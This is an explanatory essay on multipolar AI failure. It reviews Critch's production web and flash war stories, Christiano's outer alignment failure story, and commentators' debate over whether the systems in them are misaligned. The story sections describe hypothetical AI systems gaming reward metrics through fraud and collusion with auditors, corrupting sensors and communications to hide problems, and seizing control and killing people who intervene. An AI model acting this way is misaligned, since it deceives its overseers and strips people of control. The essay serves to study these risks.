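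The hidden rule can make a large difference. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer a polite answer and 40 prefer a blunt one. A single indecisive annotator who chose the polite answer 60 times out of 100 would produce the same totals, and it would be reasonable to treat her other 40 verdicts as noise. But treating the group's 40 minority verdicts the same way means that a fully optimised model gives everyone the polite answer, and the 40 people who prefer a blunt one never get it.

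Social choice research judges such rules by standards called axioms. One axiom is that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the system should not rank the second one higher. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys work that identifies conditions under which alignment methods provably violate such axioms. In a classic puzzle, three annotators rank three answers in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scoring function can match all three majorities, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A also scores higher than C.

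According to this survey, alignment includes finding fair principles for incorporating the different values that people actually hold. This approach makes the choice of rule explicit and open to argument, but Gibbard's theorem still applies to whichever rule people choose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists strategic behaviour and manipulation among its main themes.

Disagreement of this kind is probably a bigger threat to fairness than to survival, which nearly everyone wants. If all twelve owners expect some other plan to turn out better than draining the reservoir, no Pareto-optimal policy will knowingly drain it. A shared system could still run a risk that all its principals underestimate, or one that falls only on people who aren't its principals. But a race among the owners to pump first could drain the reservoir only if they used separate systems.

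### Two firms with a loyal system each

Suppose two firms, A and B, each have an AI system that decides whether to test new products thoroughly (restrain) or release them as soon as possible (race). Each system serves its owner perfectly. The payoffs below include everything the owners care about, such as profit, conscience and fear of an accident, and firm A's payoff is listed first.

| | Firm B restrains | Firm B races |
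|---|---|---|
| Firm A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If firm B holds back, firm A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If firm B races, firm A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for firm A either way, and the same is true for firm B. Both systems therefore race, and each owner gets 2, when each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Neither system has made a mistake or pursued a goal of its own, and each owner would have made the same choice herself.

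The trouble comes from the number of principals. If one person owned both firms and wanted the largest total, she would have both restrain, because that yields 6 and the other outcomes yield 5 or 4. A system that the two owners shared would do the same if it gave firm A a weight between one third and two thirds. Outside that range, it would let the favoured firm race while the other restrained. It would never have both race, because both owners prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

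Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, formally distinguish the two kinds of failure. A failure of control happens when an agent does not act in line with its principal's preferences, and a failure of cooperation happens when the agents do not work well together. Either kind can come from differing preferences or a lack of competence. The two firms have no control problem, and their whole loss comes from a failure of cooperation.

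The example shows that aligning each system with its owner does not logically guarantee a good result for the owners together. Defenders of the disputed claim must therefore rely on its other condition, that the humans are competent, or on the systems' ability to reach an agreement.

The argument doesn't establish how large the loss is. It would work just as well if both firms got 2.99 from racing, and each owner would then lose only a hundredth of a point. A very large loss can even remove the dilemma. If each owner lost 1,000 when both firms raced, firm A would rather hold back and take its 1 than race against a racing rival. Racing remains the better reply only if holding back alone is even worse, perhaps because a single racer is enough to cause the disaster and the firm that held back suffers it without having earned anything first. A scenario in which this kind of competition ends in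 extinction therefore needs an explanation of why holding back would not save anyone.

The rules of the game leave out binding agreements, so the example also doesn't show that capable agents would fail to reach one. Suppose the firms sign a contract that requires a firm to pay the other 1.5 if it races while the other restrains. Racing against a restrained rival now yields 2.5 instead of 4, and restraining against a racer yields 2.5 instead of 1. Restraint is now better whatever the rival does. An aligned system might well suggest such a contract to its owner. Somebody would have to be able to detect racing and collect the payment, and the firms would only sign if enforcement cost each of them less than the 1 point it gains.

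Repeated interaction can sustain restraint even without a contract. If each firm holds back until the other races, and then races forever, a firm that races first gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, whereas it would get 3 every round if both kept holding back. Holding back is at least as good as racing first if the chance of another round is at least one half. But firms cannot rely on this if the first mistake could be a catastrophe that leaves no later rounds.

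A bargain between the two firms would also leave out everyone else. Critch's main worry in the Future of Life Institute's 2020 interview is externalities, costs that fall on people outside a transaction. Suppose the two firms agree on a joint venture worth 5 to each of them that costs the public 20. Each system serves its owner and the owners cooperate perfectly, but the public is neither system's principal and has no say in the deal.

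## What happens in the production web stories?

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch tells four versions of a story about automated companies and two of a story about a war. Each one ends in human extinction. The stories are about competition and shifting harm onto others, on the scale of whole economies and armies. Critch wants readers to focus on the process that the companies and machines all take part in, rather than on the individual companies and machines.

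### A walk to a restaurant

Critch calls such a process a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. It tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person gets distracted and wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front tends to choose the route, and people can change places without changing where the group ends up.

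A process can have one property without the other. On a guided tour, a tourist who wanders off soon rejoins the group, but it matters who fills which role, because the tour ends if the guide goes home. In a line of people passing buckets to a fire, anyone can stand anywhere, but the water stops if one person leaves and nobody closes the gap.

If you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to get her to leave the group. Similarly, Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down a particular system or company would not stop some dangerous processes involving AI, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society. He therefore sees preventing harmful RAAPs as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good result. He thinks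 some RAAPs are good, and supports a proposal to have regulators' methods compete in something like a market, so that regulation keeps up with technology.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, explained "agent-agnostic" in terms of roles, such as producer and consumer. To explain where a market is heading, he would ask whether it has monopolies, where regulation applies, whether companies are likely to capture their regulators, and whether workers have unions. He thinks these facts explain more than the conduct of particular firms. He also thinks multipolar failure is most likely to come about through particular forms of market failure, which might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

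### Version 1a: management first

The first version begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which analyze a company's cash flows, workflows, messages and personal relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them and settle some conflicts. It spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives. Companies that automate less begin to fall behind and come under pressure to automate more.

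The most automated companies respond faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively. They increasingly trade with one another. Some supply materials, land, construction or power, and a new kind of "precision manufacturing" company can use robots to build almost anything from these inputs. Together they form the production web, which can run without input from outside companies. One of its members develops an engineering assistant that can also improve the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers with software and robots, and have given the workers generous retirement packages.

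Up to this point, people have done well. Goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies now make deals so quickly that human-run banks slow them down, and they switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators can no longer follow a trail of ordinary payments, and they learn little from audits about how the companies produce so much. Even the worried board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

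The law doesn't help either. American antitrust policy relies on the consumer welfare standard, so a case against a company has to show that its conduct harms consumers, for example by raising prices. That is hard to show when companies flood the market with cheap goods. Under Gilbert's new grounds for antitrust action, a regulator could object to the loss of human oversight even while prices were falling.

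Eventually everyone realises that the companies are pursuing objectives incompatible with humanity's long-term survival. By then nobody can stop them, because their facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease people, so less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until no one can survive.

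Critch loosely describes each company's objective as "maximizing production" within its industry. He adds that its true objective is a large and opaque network of parameters that training shaped during the early boom in management software. His critics cited these two sentences as evidence that the systems were misaligned with their own users all along.

### Versions 1b, 1c and 1d

In version 1b, the first breakthrough is software that writes code from an engineer's plain-language instructions. Engineers automate their own jobs, and some companies use the software to build automated negotiators. Software that automates management comes later, and the story then continues as before.

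Banks and governments do more in Version 1c. Some banks automate themselves so that they can keep handling the companies' money. Regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract production web companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules too or lose importance. When people ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

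The first two versions differ in who does what and when, so together they illustrate agent-agnosticism. Version 1c better illustrates robustness, because people in it try to push the process off course and fail. None of the versions is evidence that a real economy would behave this way, since Critch chose the ending of each. They show only that he can rearrange the steps without making the story obviously incoherent. Critch similarly says that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably do so because the market forces behind them seem realistic.

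Version 1d happens much faster. On day 1, a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency and releases free software for automated bargaining. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). In this story, DAOs are automated brokers that search the web for profitable business relationships, arrange them by email, and collect a share of the profits through "smart contracts", programs that carry out a deal's terms automatically. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60.

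By day 90, many of the DAOs can predict the behaviour of human institutions, including the stock market. Some secretly run news sites that release true information at moments chosen to push companies into deals. By day 150, the DAOs do business with almost every major company. During the second half of the year, a wealthy DAO starts giving away solar-powered houses. It employs about 100,000 carpenters, whose teams use robots to help build 10,000 houses a day. By the end of the year, more robots have raised the rate to 100,000 a day. Homeowners who might have called for regulation receive cars, yachts or new houses.

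Early in the second year, a DAO persuades the nuclear powers to disarm, and armed drones visit some of the leaders to pressure them. Three DAOs then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory builds five more per day until it runs out of resources. If none ran out, the number would grow sixfold each day, and a single factory would become about 60 million in ten days. The three DAOs avoid fighting by dividing the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Over the following months, humans realise what is happening, but too late to stop it.

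This version is a weaker example of an agent-agnostic process because an investigator could point to the DAO that planted a news story or the one that threatened a president, and the plot would change a good deal without such tactics. The story is deliberately fast, with machines making most of the decisions, because Critch thinks this will make it easier for computer scientists to specify exactly what is going on. They could then ask what changes if humans carry out some of the steps more slowly. He also thinks that self-copying factories are more likely in a multipolar world than a unipolar one, since competition favours whoever can produce fastest.

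In all four versions, companies automate more and more, and people gradually lose control and then die. The plot depends on regulators eventually falling behind, but not on exactly when they do, or on whether banks disappear or automate themselves.

### The flash war

Critch applies the same idea to weapons. Two countries each develop AI to monitor foreign arsenals, such as nuclear missiles or fleets of autonomous weapons, hoping to deter an attack by the other. In the first version, the systems have orders to retaliate automatically against any apparent attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the second version, the systems report to human teams, who are publicly instructed to retaliate in the same way. A malfunction misinforms one team, and the resulting war again kills everyone.

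Both versions share the process of deterrence, in which each country answers a grave threat with one of its own. A more accurate detector would make the war less likely, so it is reasonable to call the war an accident. But a false alarm would not kill everyone if neither country had threatened annihilation. Critch refers to Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's idea of "structural risk", which in this case comes from the two countries' distrust and their lack of any way to de-escalate. Someone could therefore work on the detectors, the relationship between the countries, or both.

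Whether a human or a machine decides to retaliate may matter more than Critch allows. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were coming, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In the second flash war, nobody on the team has such doubts, or nobody acts on them. A human team that disbelieved even half of false alarms would halve the chance that a given malfunction starts a war. The process would still be dangerous, but its outcome would depend on who filled one of the roles. Jesse Clifton later proposed a flash war in which the AI systems sincerely give their leaders bad advice.

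Critch thinks a fast war may be more likely to end in extinction, because a slow one gives people more chances to make peace. But a slow war could also end in extinction. In his example, two sides in a world war reluctantly keep building deadlier robots to hunt each other's citizens and leaders, until nobody is left.

### Competition as a control loop

Critch suggests that a robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it going. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when a room gets too cold. If someone opens a window, it keeps the room warm by running the heating for longer. In the production web, the control loop is competition. Suppose a construction company keeps its human managers. It takes a week to answer requests that its rivals answer in a minute, so it loses customers and has to automate or shrink. Either way, automated companies end up doing more of the work.

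This would let people predict some features of the future without the details. For example, they could expect software to take over both management and engineering without knowing which would come first. They would also know where to intervene, since weakening the loop would affect every company at once. Critch only wants readers to look for causes of this kind in addition to the usual companies, governments and machines, not to imagine the loop as an agent with wishes.

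The comparison leaves out how strong the loop is. A weak heater might never warm a room with an open window. Critch doesn't estimate how much business a company would lose by keeping some human oversight, or how soon. If companies lost half their customers within a year, few could resist the pressure to remove it. But if they lost one customer in a thousand, they could keep their managers for decades, and governments would have that long to change the rules. It is therefore much easier to accept that companies would be pushed to reduce human oversight than that the stories would end as they do.

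Critch offers two ways to explain that ending:

- On the agent-focused explanation, many agents destroyed humanity together. Each played a significant role, though none was primarily responsible. The natural remedy is to make sure that every agent has a strong enough preference against the marginalisation and extinction of humans.
- On the agent-agnostic explanation, competitive pressure to produce led to processes that gradually excluded people from control and then from existence. The natural remedy is to reduce the pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for the competitors to interact.

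Critch says the two explanations are compatible, just as chemical and biological descriptions of the human body are. He calls both kinds of remedy "valuable, complementary, and arguably necessary", so he isn't claiming that work on individual systems is pointless. The first remedy does require something other than intent alignment, however, since an aligned system might have no preference of its own about whether humanity survives. The second remedy is still vague. Critch acknowledges that someone needs to work out what a "tolerable level" of pressure would be in each industry, and what would convince the competitors that a new arrangement is more cooperative than the old one.

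The works he credits that are closest to the production web are Scott Alexander's writing on an "ascended economy" of companies that run without humans, which Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger also discuss, and Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac". For the role of structure, he credits Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, work by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues on races between AI developers, and Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*.

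### Would companies and governments behave this way?

LessWrong readers later reassessed posts from 2021, and 238 people voted. Critch's post ranked twentieth among the 149 that had received at least one review, and Christiano's story from the following week ranked eighteenth (*Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, 2023). Each received $400 (*Prizes for the 2021 Review*, 2023).

The post's most enthusiastic review, by Adam Shimi, appears in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* (2023). He called it one of the most important posts ever written on AI doom scenarios because it shows that a catastrophe doesn't require an agent that takes over the world. He had made everyone he mentored on alignment study it. Another reader replied that the biggest problems do involve agency and that the post, though well written, distracts from them.

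Shimi also found some of Critch's assumptions unconvincing. He said that almost all the scenarios assume that much of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. But large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a company that automates. He expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors.

Part of this objection fails because the production web doesn't need every company to automate, only enough of them to supply one another. A bank that still uses paper forms wouldn't stop it. But the web does need land, raw materials and electricity, and the industries that supply them often have little competition. In many places, one company supplies all the electricity under a regulator's supervision. It would not lose its customers by keeping human managers, and it could refuse to connect a factory that nobody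 can inspect. Critch would have to explain why companies like this would automate too, or how the web could operate without them.

A commenter on the post raised a different objection, that the slow stories require people to keep failing to coordinate even when they have the opportunity and good reasons to shut the systems down. Several such opportunities occur in versions 1a and 1c.

| What happens | What people could still do | Why this doesn't stop the process in the story |
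|---|---|---|
| Software replaces managers (1a) | Require a person to approve large decisions | Companies that automate less fall behind |
| Companies stop using human-managed currencies (1a) | Ban untraceable payments | Critch gives no reason |
| Boards cannot tell whether their companies serve people (1a) | Order the companies to slow down | The boards are "overwhelmed" |
| Regulators demand detailed reports (1c) | Agree on common rules with other countries | Countries with looser rules attract the companies |
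| People ask for a shutdown (1c) | Shut the web down by force | It would mean civil war |

People are clearly unable to act only in the last case, and they reach it by missing the earlier opportunities. The fourth case is the most convincing, because the countries are in the same position as the two firms that race to release products. The second is the least convincing. Governments already require banks to report suspicious payments, and they have an obvious interest in taxing companies that produce so much.

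The commenter could find no exact historical precedent for such a long failure, though the response to COVID-19 and the years before the Second World War came close. One could also treat human incompetence as part of the scenario instead of a flaw in it. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence) criticizes most stories about AI catastrophe for assuming fairly competent humans. It names Critch's post as one of the few that begin to explore human incompetence, though not as a major explicit theme. On this reading, the production web is still a possible future but no longer a counterexample to a claim about competent humans.

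Version 1d is less vulnerable to this difficulty because people have only about a year to react, and for much of that year few of them know how much of the economy the DAOs influence. But it requires much more capable technology, because within that year the DAOs have to learn to predict human institutions, invent new industrial machines and build them around the world.

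## How does Christiano's story of April 2021 differ, and how have others classed the two?

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes much the same boom as the production web, but the trouble starts with what people train their AI systems to do. He had written it a few months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him to publish it. The story isn't his best guess, because in it alignment is harder than he expects, society handles AI more competently than he expects, and the outcome is still worse than he expects. He puts it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count, so he sees at least an 80% chance that alignment turns out easier than in the story. He also assumes away most of the inner alignment problem by supposing that every system ends up pursuing a natural extension of what its training rewarded.

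### Judging machines by their results

AI systems start running factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Others design the factories and the robots in them, choose investments, and help the American defence department decide which drones to buy. Investors see huge solar farms going up and fear missing out. American policymakers mostly want the boom to go as fast in the United States as in China, because a country that lags by even a few years might become irrelevant.

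At first, people can judge the systems' plans. An engineer can look at a factory design and reward the system that produced it if the design is good. Then the designs become too complicated for anyone to say why one robot is better than another, and investment advice comes to depend on strange predictions about where the economy will be in six months. So people reward results instead, checking that money arrives in their accounts, that customers like the products, and that American cities survive the war games. The story develops the first part of Christiano's 2019 post "What failure looks like", in which society gets better at pursuing goals it can measure and loses the ability to pursue those it can't.

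In Christiano's story, rewarding results soon causes some embarrassing failures. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the balance looks excellent until the client tries to withdraw it. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports a great quarter that doesn't match any actual revenue. In a war game, the drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt its outgoing communications to make everything look fine.

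These problems are easy to fix. The adviser gets a large penalty if the client later discovers a fraud, training uses the corrected figures if someone corrects an audit, and satellites also watch the city. The systems learn that this month's numbers are only a clue to what people will eventually reward, and that nothing must look suspicious next year either. People then audit the auditors, put cameras in their offices, and add a hundred more in case someone tampers with one.

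Each fix makes deception harder to keep up but still penalises only the deception that people discover. Suppose an owner in the valley pays her AI manager according to a water gauge in the reservoir, and the manager jams the gauge. She adds a second gauge, surprise inspections and a heavy fine. Saving water is now easier than fooling her, so the manager saves water, perhaps for years. But it is still working for good readings, and if it ever finds a safe way to get them without saving water, it will.

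### When the checks stop working

The automated economy grows more and more remote from the people it is supposed to serve. Its factories mostly make components for other automated factories. Human chief executives decide how to delegate, but they sound as if they understand their companies only because AI assistants write their talking points. Many people find this frightening, but they are also getting beautiful new homes and great products, and nobody can point to any harm.

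Society even deals with one serious threat. Drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without being traced to an owner, so every city needs automated defences. New regulations then make attacks traceable, using many cameras and complicated bookkeeping, and whoever is responsible has to pay. In effect, every AI system in the world now has a reason not to hurt people in ways that others would detect. States also sign treaties against the worst abuses. Hardly anyone understands how the rules or treaties work, but people can tell they are working because no one is dying.

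For a while, AI watchdogs can explain why a development might cause trouble later, and people act on the warnings. Eventually the warnings become too complicated to check. Auditors trained in the ordinary way report no problem, while auditors trained to be more sceptical always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms a human would follow. Investigators who take a factory apart find masses of incomprehensible components, and they have to ask another AI system whether the factory makes widgets or weapons.

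Then the means of detecting problems fail completely. AI systems plant vulnerabilities in the sensors, physically destroy some of them, seize data centres, and replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. People would have used forecasts to prevent any catastrophe that was going to show up on camera, so the one that does happen does not appear in the reports. Christiano later told a reader that people would most likely either die as a side effect of the attack on the sensors or live on, happy but powerless, on a negligible fraction of the AI systems' resources.

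Better sensors would not have helped for long. People can use existing sensors to build and test new ones, but this only improves scores they already know how to measure. To catch what those sensors miss, someone has to think of a new way people could be fooled, or tell real warnings from false ones. By the end, people do this far too slowly to keep up with the automated world.

One reader doubted that the machines would become so mysterious. The reader argued that somebody understands each layer of today's enormously complex technology, and that there would still be reports on how well each design performs for its cost. Christiano replied that he is afraid of relying on this sort of understanding, which is based on reports about outcomes. If people use such reports to reduce the number of near misses, they may only turn the near misses into full catastrophes.

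Another reader asked why no security system would expose the plot to earn a large reward. Christiano answered that if an AI system could make people understand the danger, they would train one to do so. So the plot has to be one that people don't recognise as bad even after someone points out all its pitfalls. It might involve new AI systems that work in ways people cannot constrain. The story depends heavily on this step, and Christiano said it was one of the main places where the story is more pessimistic than he is. He thought AI systems would more likely have enough time before then to solve alignment or help establish a safer political order.

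Wei Dai, another researcher on the forum, thought something else would go wrong first, such as countries and political factions using AI-powered propaganda until people went collectively insane. Christiano expected AI systems to screen messages for their users, and thought a defender about as sophisticated as the attacker could usually recognise a manipulative message. But he too doubted that society would be as competent and unified as it is in his story. In another version, which he didn't write, AI systems commit widespread fraud, people shout at one another, and the institutions that should correct this break down much earlier.

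### What competition and coordination do in the story

Competition affects how fast people adopt the systems and whether they can stop. Christiano assumes that AI works well enough that everyone who wants to stay competitive needs it. Before the end, people still understand the economy well enough to shut it down, or at least to leave the new factories idle while experts work out what is happening. But a country that did this alone would have to accept military irrelevance, and its AI systems can forecast well what would happen if China carried on.

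The systems get the wrong goals from their training, not from competition. If a single world government had trained its AI advisers and factory managers by results, they would still have learned to make things look good, although the government could have used them more cautiously. Some developers in the story probably also build "rogue" systems that don't try to look good to people. Christiano thinks these account for only a minority of the competitive pressure, because sensors and occasional expensive audits don't slow everybody else down very much.

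A reader suggested that while people could still stop, they might use AI negotiators to broker an international agreement. Christiano did not think this was infeasible, and said that although it was not the intervention he was most focused on, it "may be the easiest way to avoid this failure". So although he calls the story an alignment failure, he accepts that coordination could prevent it without anyone solving alignment.

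Christiano guessed that getting from a somewhat strange world to the end of the transformation would take between 3 and 30 years, depending on where one starts counting. His story is set near the short end of that range, which felt a bit fast to him. He would find a faster transformation much scarier and a slower one significantly less scary, mostly because people would have more time to solve the problem.

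### The two stories side by side

| | The production web | Christiano's story |
|---|---|---|
| What do the machines want? | Loosely, to maximise production in their industries | Outcomes that people will judge to be good in hindsight |
| Why do people lose their grip? | Companies that automate less fall behind | People can judge only results, and later only reports of results |
| Who is deceived? | Boards and regulators cannot tell what the companies are doing, but eventually everyone finds out | Almost everyone, because the reports stay good to the end |
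| How does it end? | Machines use up or destroy what humans need to live | Machines seize the sensors and kill or disempower people |
| What would have prevented it? | Less competitive pressure and more cooperation between companies, or systems that strongly object to human extinction | Aligned systems that can compete, or an agreement not to deploy unaligned ones |

The deception is quite different in the two stories. In the slow versions of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, no company forges its accounts, and people eventually understand their situation. Christiano's machines create false evidence, and people lose control before the evidence looks bad. Of the three abilities that make up competence, his humans mainly lack information, while Critch's mainly can't act or reach agreements. The contrast is weaker for the fast version of the production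 web, in which the automated brokers choose news articles that make people feel good about them.

Christiano said explicitly that every machine in his story is misaligned. When Critch asked where exactly the misalignment lay, he listed decisions that the systems could easily have known their operators would hate. The adviser knows that the client will be unhappy about the Ponzi scheme. The machines that build the sensors deliberately leave openings for attackers who will make everything look fine. An aligned watchdog would have explained the danger to people as well as it could and suggested policies to avoid it.

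In Christiano's story, the systems don't need to conspire. They compete all the time, mostly in mundane ways, as the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King would compete for customers. But many of them do well by their own standards when people are deluded, so they tend to bring that about. Each system achieves its goal of making things look good, but people don't get what they want because none of the systems was trying to provide it.

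Christiano's story is not a counterexample to the claim that aligned AI and competent humans together would keep humanity in control, because its AI systems are misaligned from the start. If the story is plausible, it shows that a fairly competent society can lose control to misaligned systems, which is roughly the converse of Critch's lesson. Someone could accept both lessons and still believe the claim.

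### One failure or two?

Rohin Shah summarised both stories in issue 146 of the Alignment Newsletter and found them similar and plausible. Critch tends to present the outcome as a failure of coordination, while Christiano presents it as a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought that each story relies heavily on both failures, and would no longer seem very plausible if people eliminated either one or made it significantly less bad. Critch replied that he agreed.

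Taken literally, this goes further than the disputed claim, which requires both aligned systems and competent humans. On Shah's reading, a large enough improvement in either would make these stories implausible. Critch's agreement is a little surprising, given his view that AI systems could cause extinction even if each serves its principal well. But he was agreeing about two particular stories, which don't cover every way humanity could die out. His flash war, for example, requires only a malfunction and two governments that have promised to annihilate each other.

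"Coordination" also covers very different achievements. The people in Christiano's story coordinate fairly well, since they make drone attacks traceable and sign treaties that work. The one agreement they fail to make is to stop together while they still can. That agreement would be much harder to reach than the drone rules, which barely reduce US competitiveness. Making coordination "significantly less bad" would help only if it led to that agreement.

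Sammy Martin thought the difference between the stories was "just semantic". Critch calls the systems aligned in some relevant sense and Christiano calls them misaligned, but in both stories the systems fail to do what people want and at least partly deceive them. Martin thought Critch was pointing out the aspects of intent alignment that people are most likely to neglect, because they are hard to notice or because companies have little commercial reason to get them right. He had also objected that Critch's slow stories require people to miss one opportunity after another.

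This seems to me too hasty a reading of Christiano and Critch, because different things would have to go right to prevent each outcome. If every system told its owner honestly and clearly what it was doing and where that would lead, Christiano's story could not begin, since it depends on systems that hide things from their owners. In Critch's production web, a board could hear such an account and still keep automating because its competitors were. Martin would presumably reply that a company whose board hears this every month differs from the one Critch describes, whose board cannot tell whether it is serving people or appeasing them.

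### Could people keep watch indefinitely?

Martin suggested a more practical question, which he called "AI Safety via Constant Vigilance": could people live for a long time with AI systems that pursue some complicated measure of profit or approval that is not quite what people want? These systems would have no secret goal of their own and would still respond to feedback and incentives. People might manage it if they eased competitive pressure, built good institutions and kept a close watch. If so, it makes sense to look for harmful processes and weaken them, as Critch proposes; otherwise, somebody has to fix the systems' goals.

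Martin read Christiano's story as a counterexample, since people in it try vigilance and it works for a while before failing catastrophically. The story shows how vigilance could fail even when people take it seriously, though it can't show that it would fail in reality. Martin guessed that the two disagree because Christiano may expect checking and correcting an AI system to take more and more human effort as the system becomes more capable. Critch may expect the checks to stay fairly easy, perhaps a couple of days' work for one team, but think that even this will become too slow for a company with fast competitors.

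In the valley, an owner can check the gauges by lowering a weighted line into the reservoir. Critch would worry that she stops checking because it takes a morning and her neighbours don't bother. An agreement that all twelve owners measure the water once a month would solve this. Christiano would worry that the managers eventually replace the reservoir with a maze of underground tanks that no line can reach. The same agreement wouldn't help then, because the owners' measurements would be meaningless.

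The two worries overlap, because less competition would also slow the building of the tanks. By Christiano's account, slower change would give people more time to find a real solution. But that time helps only if someone uses it to make the managers trustworthy or to work out how to inspect the tanks.

### How later classifications sorted the stories

How later writers classed such stories depended partly on which features they compared. "Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios", by Sam Clarke and Martin (September 2021), compares scenarios by how fast AI takes over, whether one system or many do so, and what kind of misalignment is involved. It groups the slow production web with Christiano's story because both are slow, involve many systems, and start from outer misalignment. It lists the fast version separately, as a "flash economy". The grouping follows Martin's view that the systems in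 both stories are misaligned, so it isn't independent support for that view.

In his comments on Critch's post, Martin argued that a slower takeoff makes every kind of failure less dangerous, but helps much more against a single rogue system than against failures involving many systems. If takeoff is slow enough, failures like the production web would therefore be the main remaining risk.

In June 2021, Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of researchers in AI safety and governance that is sometimes mentioned alongside these stories. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause. A little over half of those invited took part. Respondents disagreed considerably, and most were very unsure of their own estimates. The scenarios included both parts of "What failure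 looks like", but respondents answered in 2020, before either 2021 story appeared, so the survey can't show which story they would have found more convincing.

"Clarifying AI X-risk", published in November 2022 by a group at DeepMind including Shah, separates the technical cause of a catastrophe from the path that leads to it. The cause may be specification gaming, in which a system exploits flawed feedback, or goal misgeneralisation, in which the feedback is sound but the system learns a different goal from it. The path may be the interaction of many systems or misaligned systems seeking power. The Ponzi scheme in Christiano's story is a clear case of specification gaming. A disaster among systems that all try to serve their principals would be hard to place in this classification, because both technical causes are faults in what a system has learned to do.

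Critch and Stuart Russell asked instead who is accountable. Their 2023 taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI classifies harms by whose actions led to them, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. They place the production web under "diffusion of responsibility", where many people create the technology and nobody is accountable for the result. Christiano's story would fit there too, since its ending results from thousands of separate decisions to train systems by results. A regulator would have much the same difficulty finding someone to hold responsible in both cases, though an engineer would look for different faults. In 2025, "Gradual Disempowerment", which Krueger co-wrote, took up the question again and argued that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any sudden seizure of power.

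## Were the AI systems in the production web misaligned?

In the comments on Critch's post, Kosoy wrote that its stories did not seem to call for any new kind of alignment research. She thought the management assistants and automated brokers were not serving the goals of their own users and owners, which is ordinary misalignment that can happen with one system and one person. Critch asked whether she was inferring misalignment from the bad ending or could name a decision in which a particular system failed its user.

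A bad ending doesn't prove that the AI systems were misaligned, because two firms can both lose by racing to release products even if each firm's system serves its owner perfectly. Telling whether the companies in the production web are in the same position requires looking at their individual decisions, and Critch describes few of them. Christiano agreed with Kosoy that the story strongly suggested misalignment, but he admitted that the lack of concrete decisions made it hard to be sure, and he asked Critch to supply some.

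### Where do the shareholders drop out?

Christiano asked why a company would aim to maximise production if it were aligned with its shareholders, who want production only for what it brings them. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes the companies' "true objectives" as opaque, which sounded to him like a direct statement that the companies are misaligned. Critch might have meant that the AI systems inside a company are aligned but the company as a whole is not, but Christiano found little in the post about how that happens.

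He accepted much of the economics. An aligned company would also automate fully, trade with the other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as it could. Competition explains this behavior but not what the companies do with the proceeds. Suppose two farm managers in the valley get the same harvest and put most of the profits into new greenhouses. The first does so because the owner wants a bigger farm, and the second because it wants greenhouses itself. Their accounts look identical until the owners ask for some of the money, and then only the first manager pays.

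Competition rewards both managers equally, so it gives no reason to expect that the second kind will take over. Christiano could think of two ways a system might come to want production for its own sake. Someone who wanted production as a means might have delegated to a system that wants it as an end, which would be an ordinary alignment failure. Or many systems might somehow, through their interactions, come to pursue production in a way that none of them did separately, but Critch hadn't described anything like that.

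Christiano also asked what would be different if the traders were human. People already compete, and those who produce more gain influence. He thinks most of what they make still ends up as something people want, and that if anything they make too little. Critch replied that humanity is already on a slippery slope, since many people feel used by their employers in ways that have nothing to do with their values. Christiano called this an important complaint, but one about an economy that serves owners, managers and skilled workers better than the typical line worker. Inequality doesn't explain why the owners in the production web lose everything too.

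His remaining questions were about the later stages of the story:

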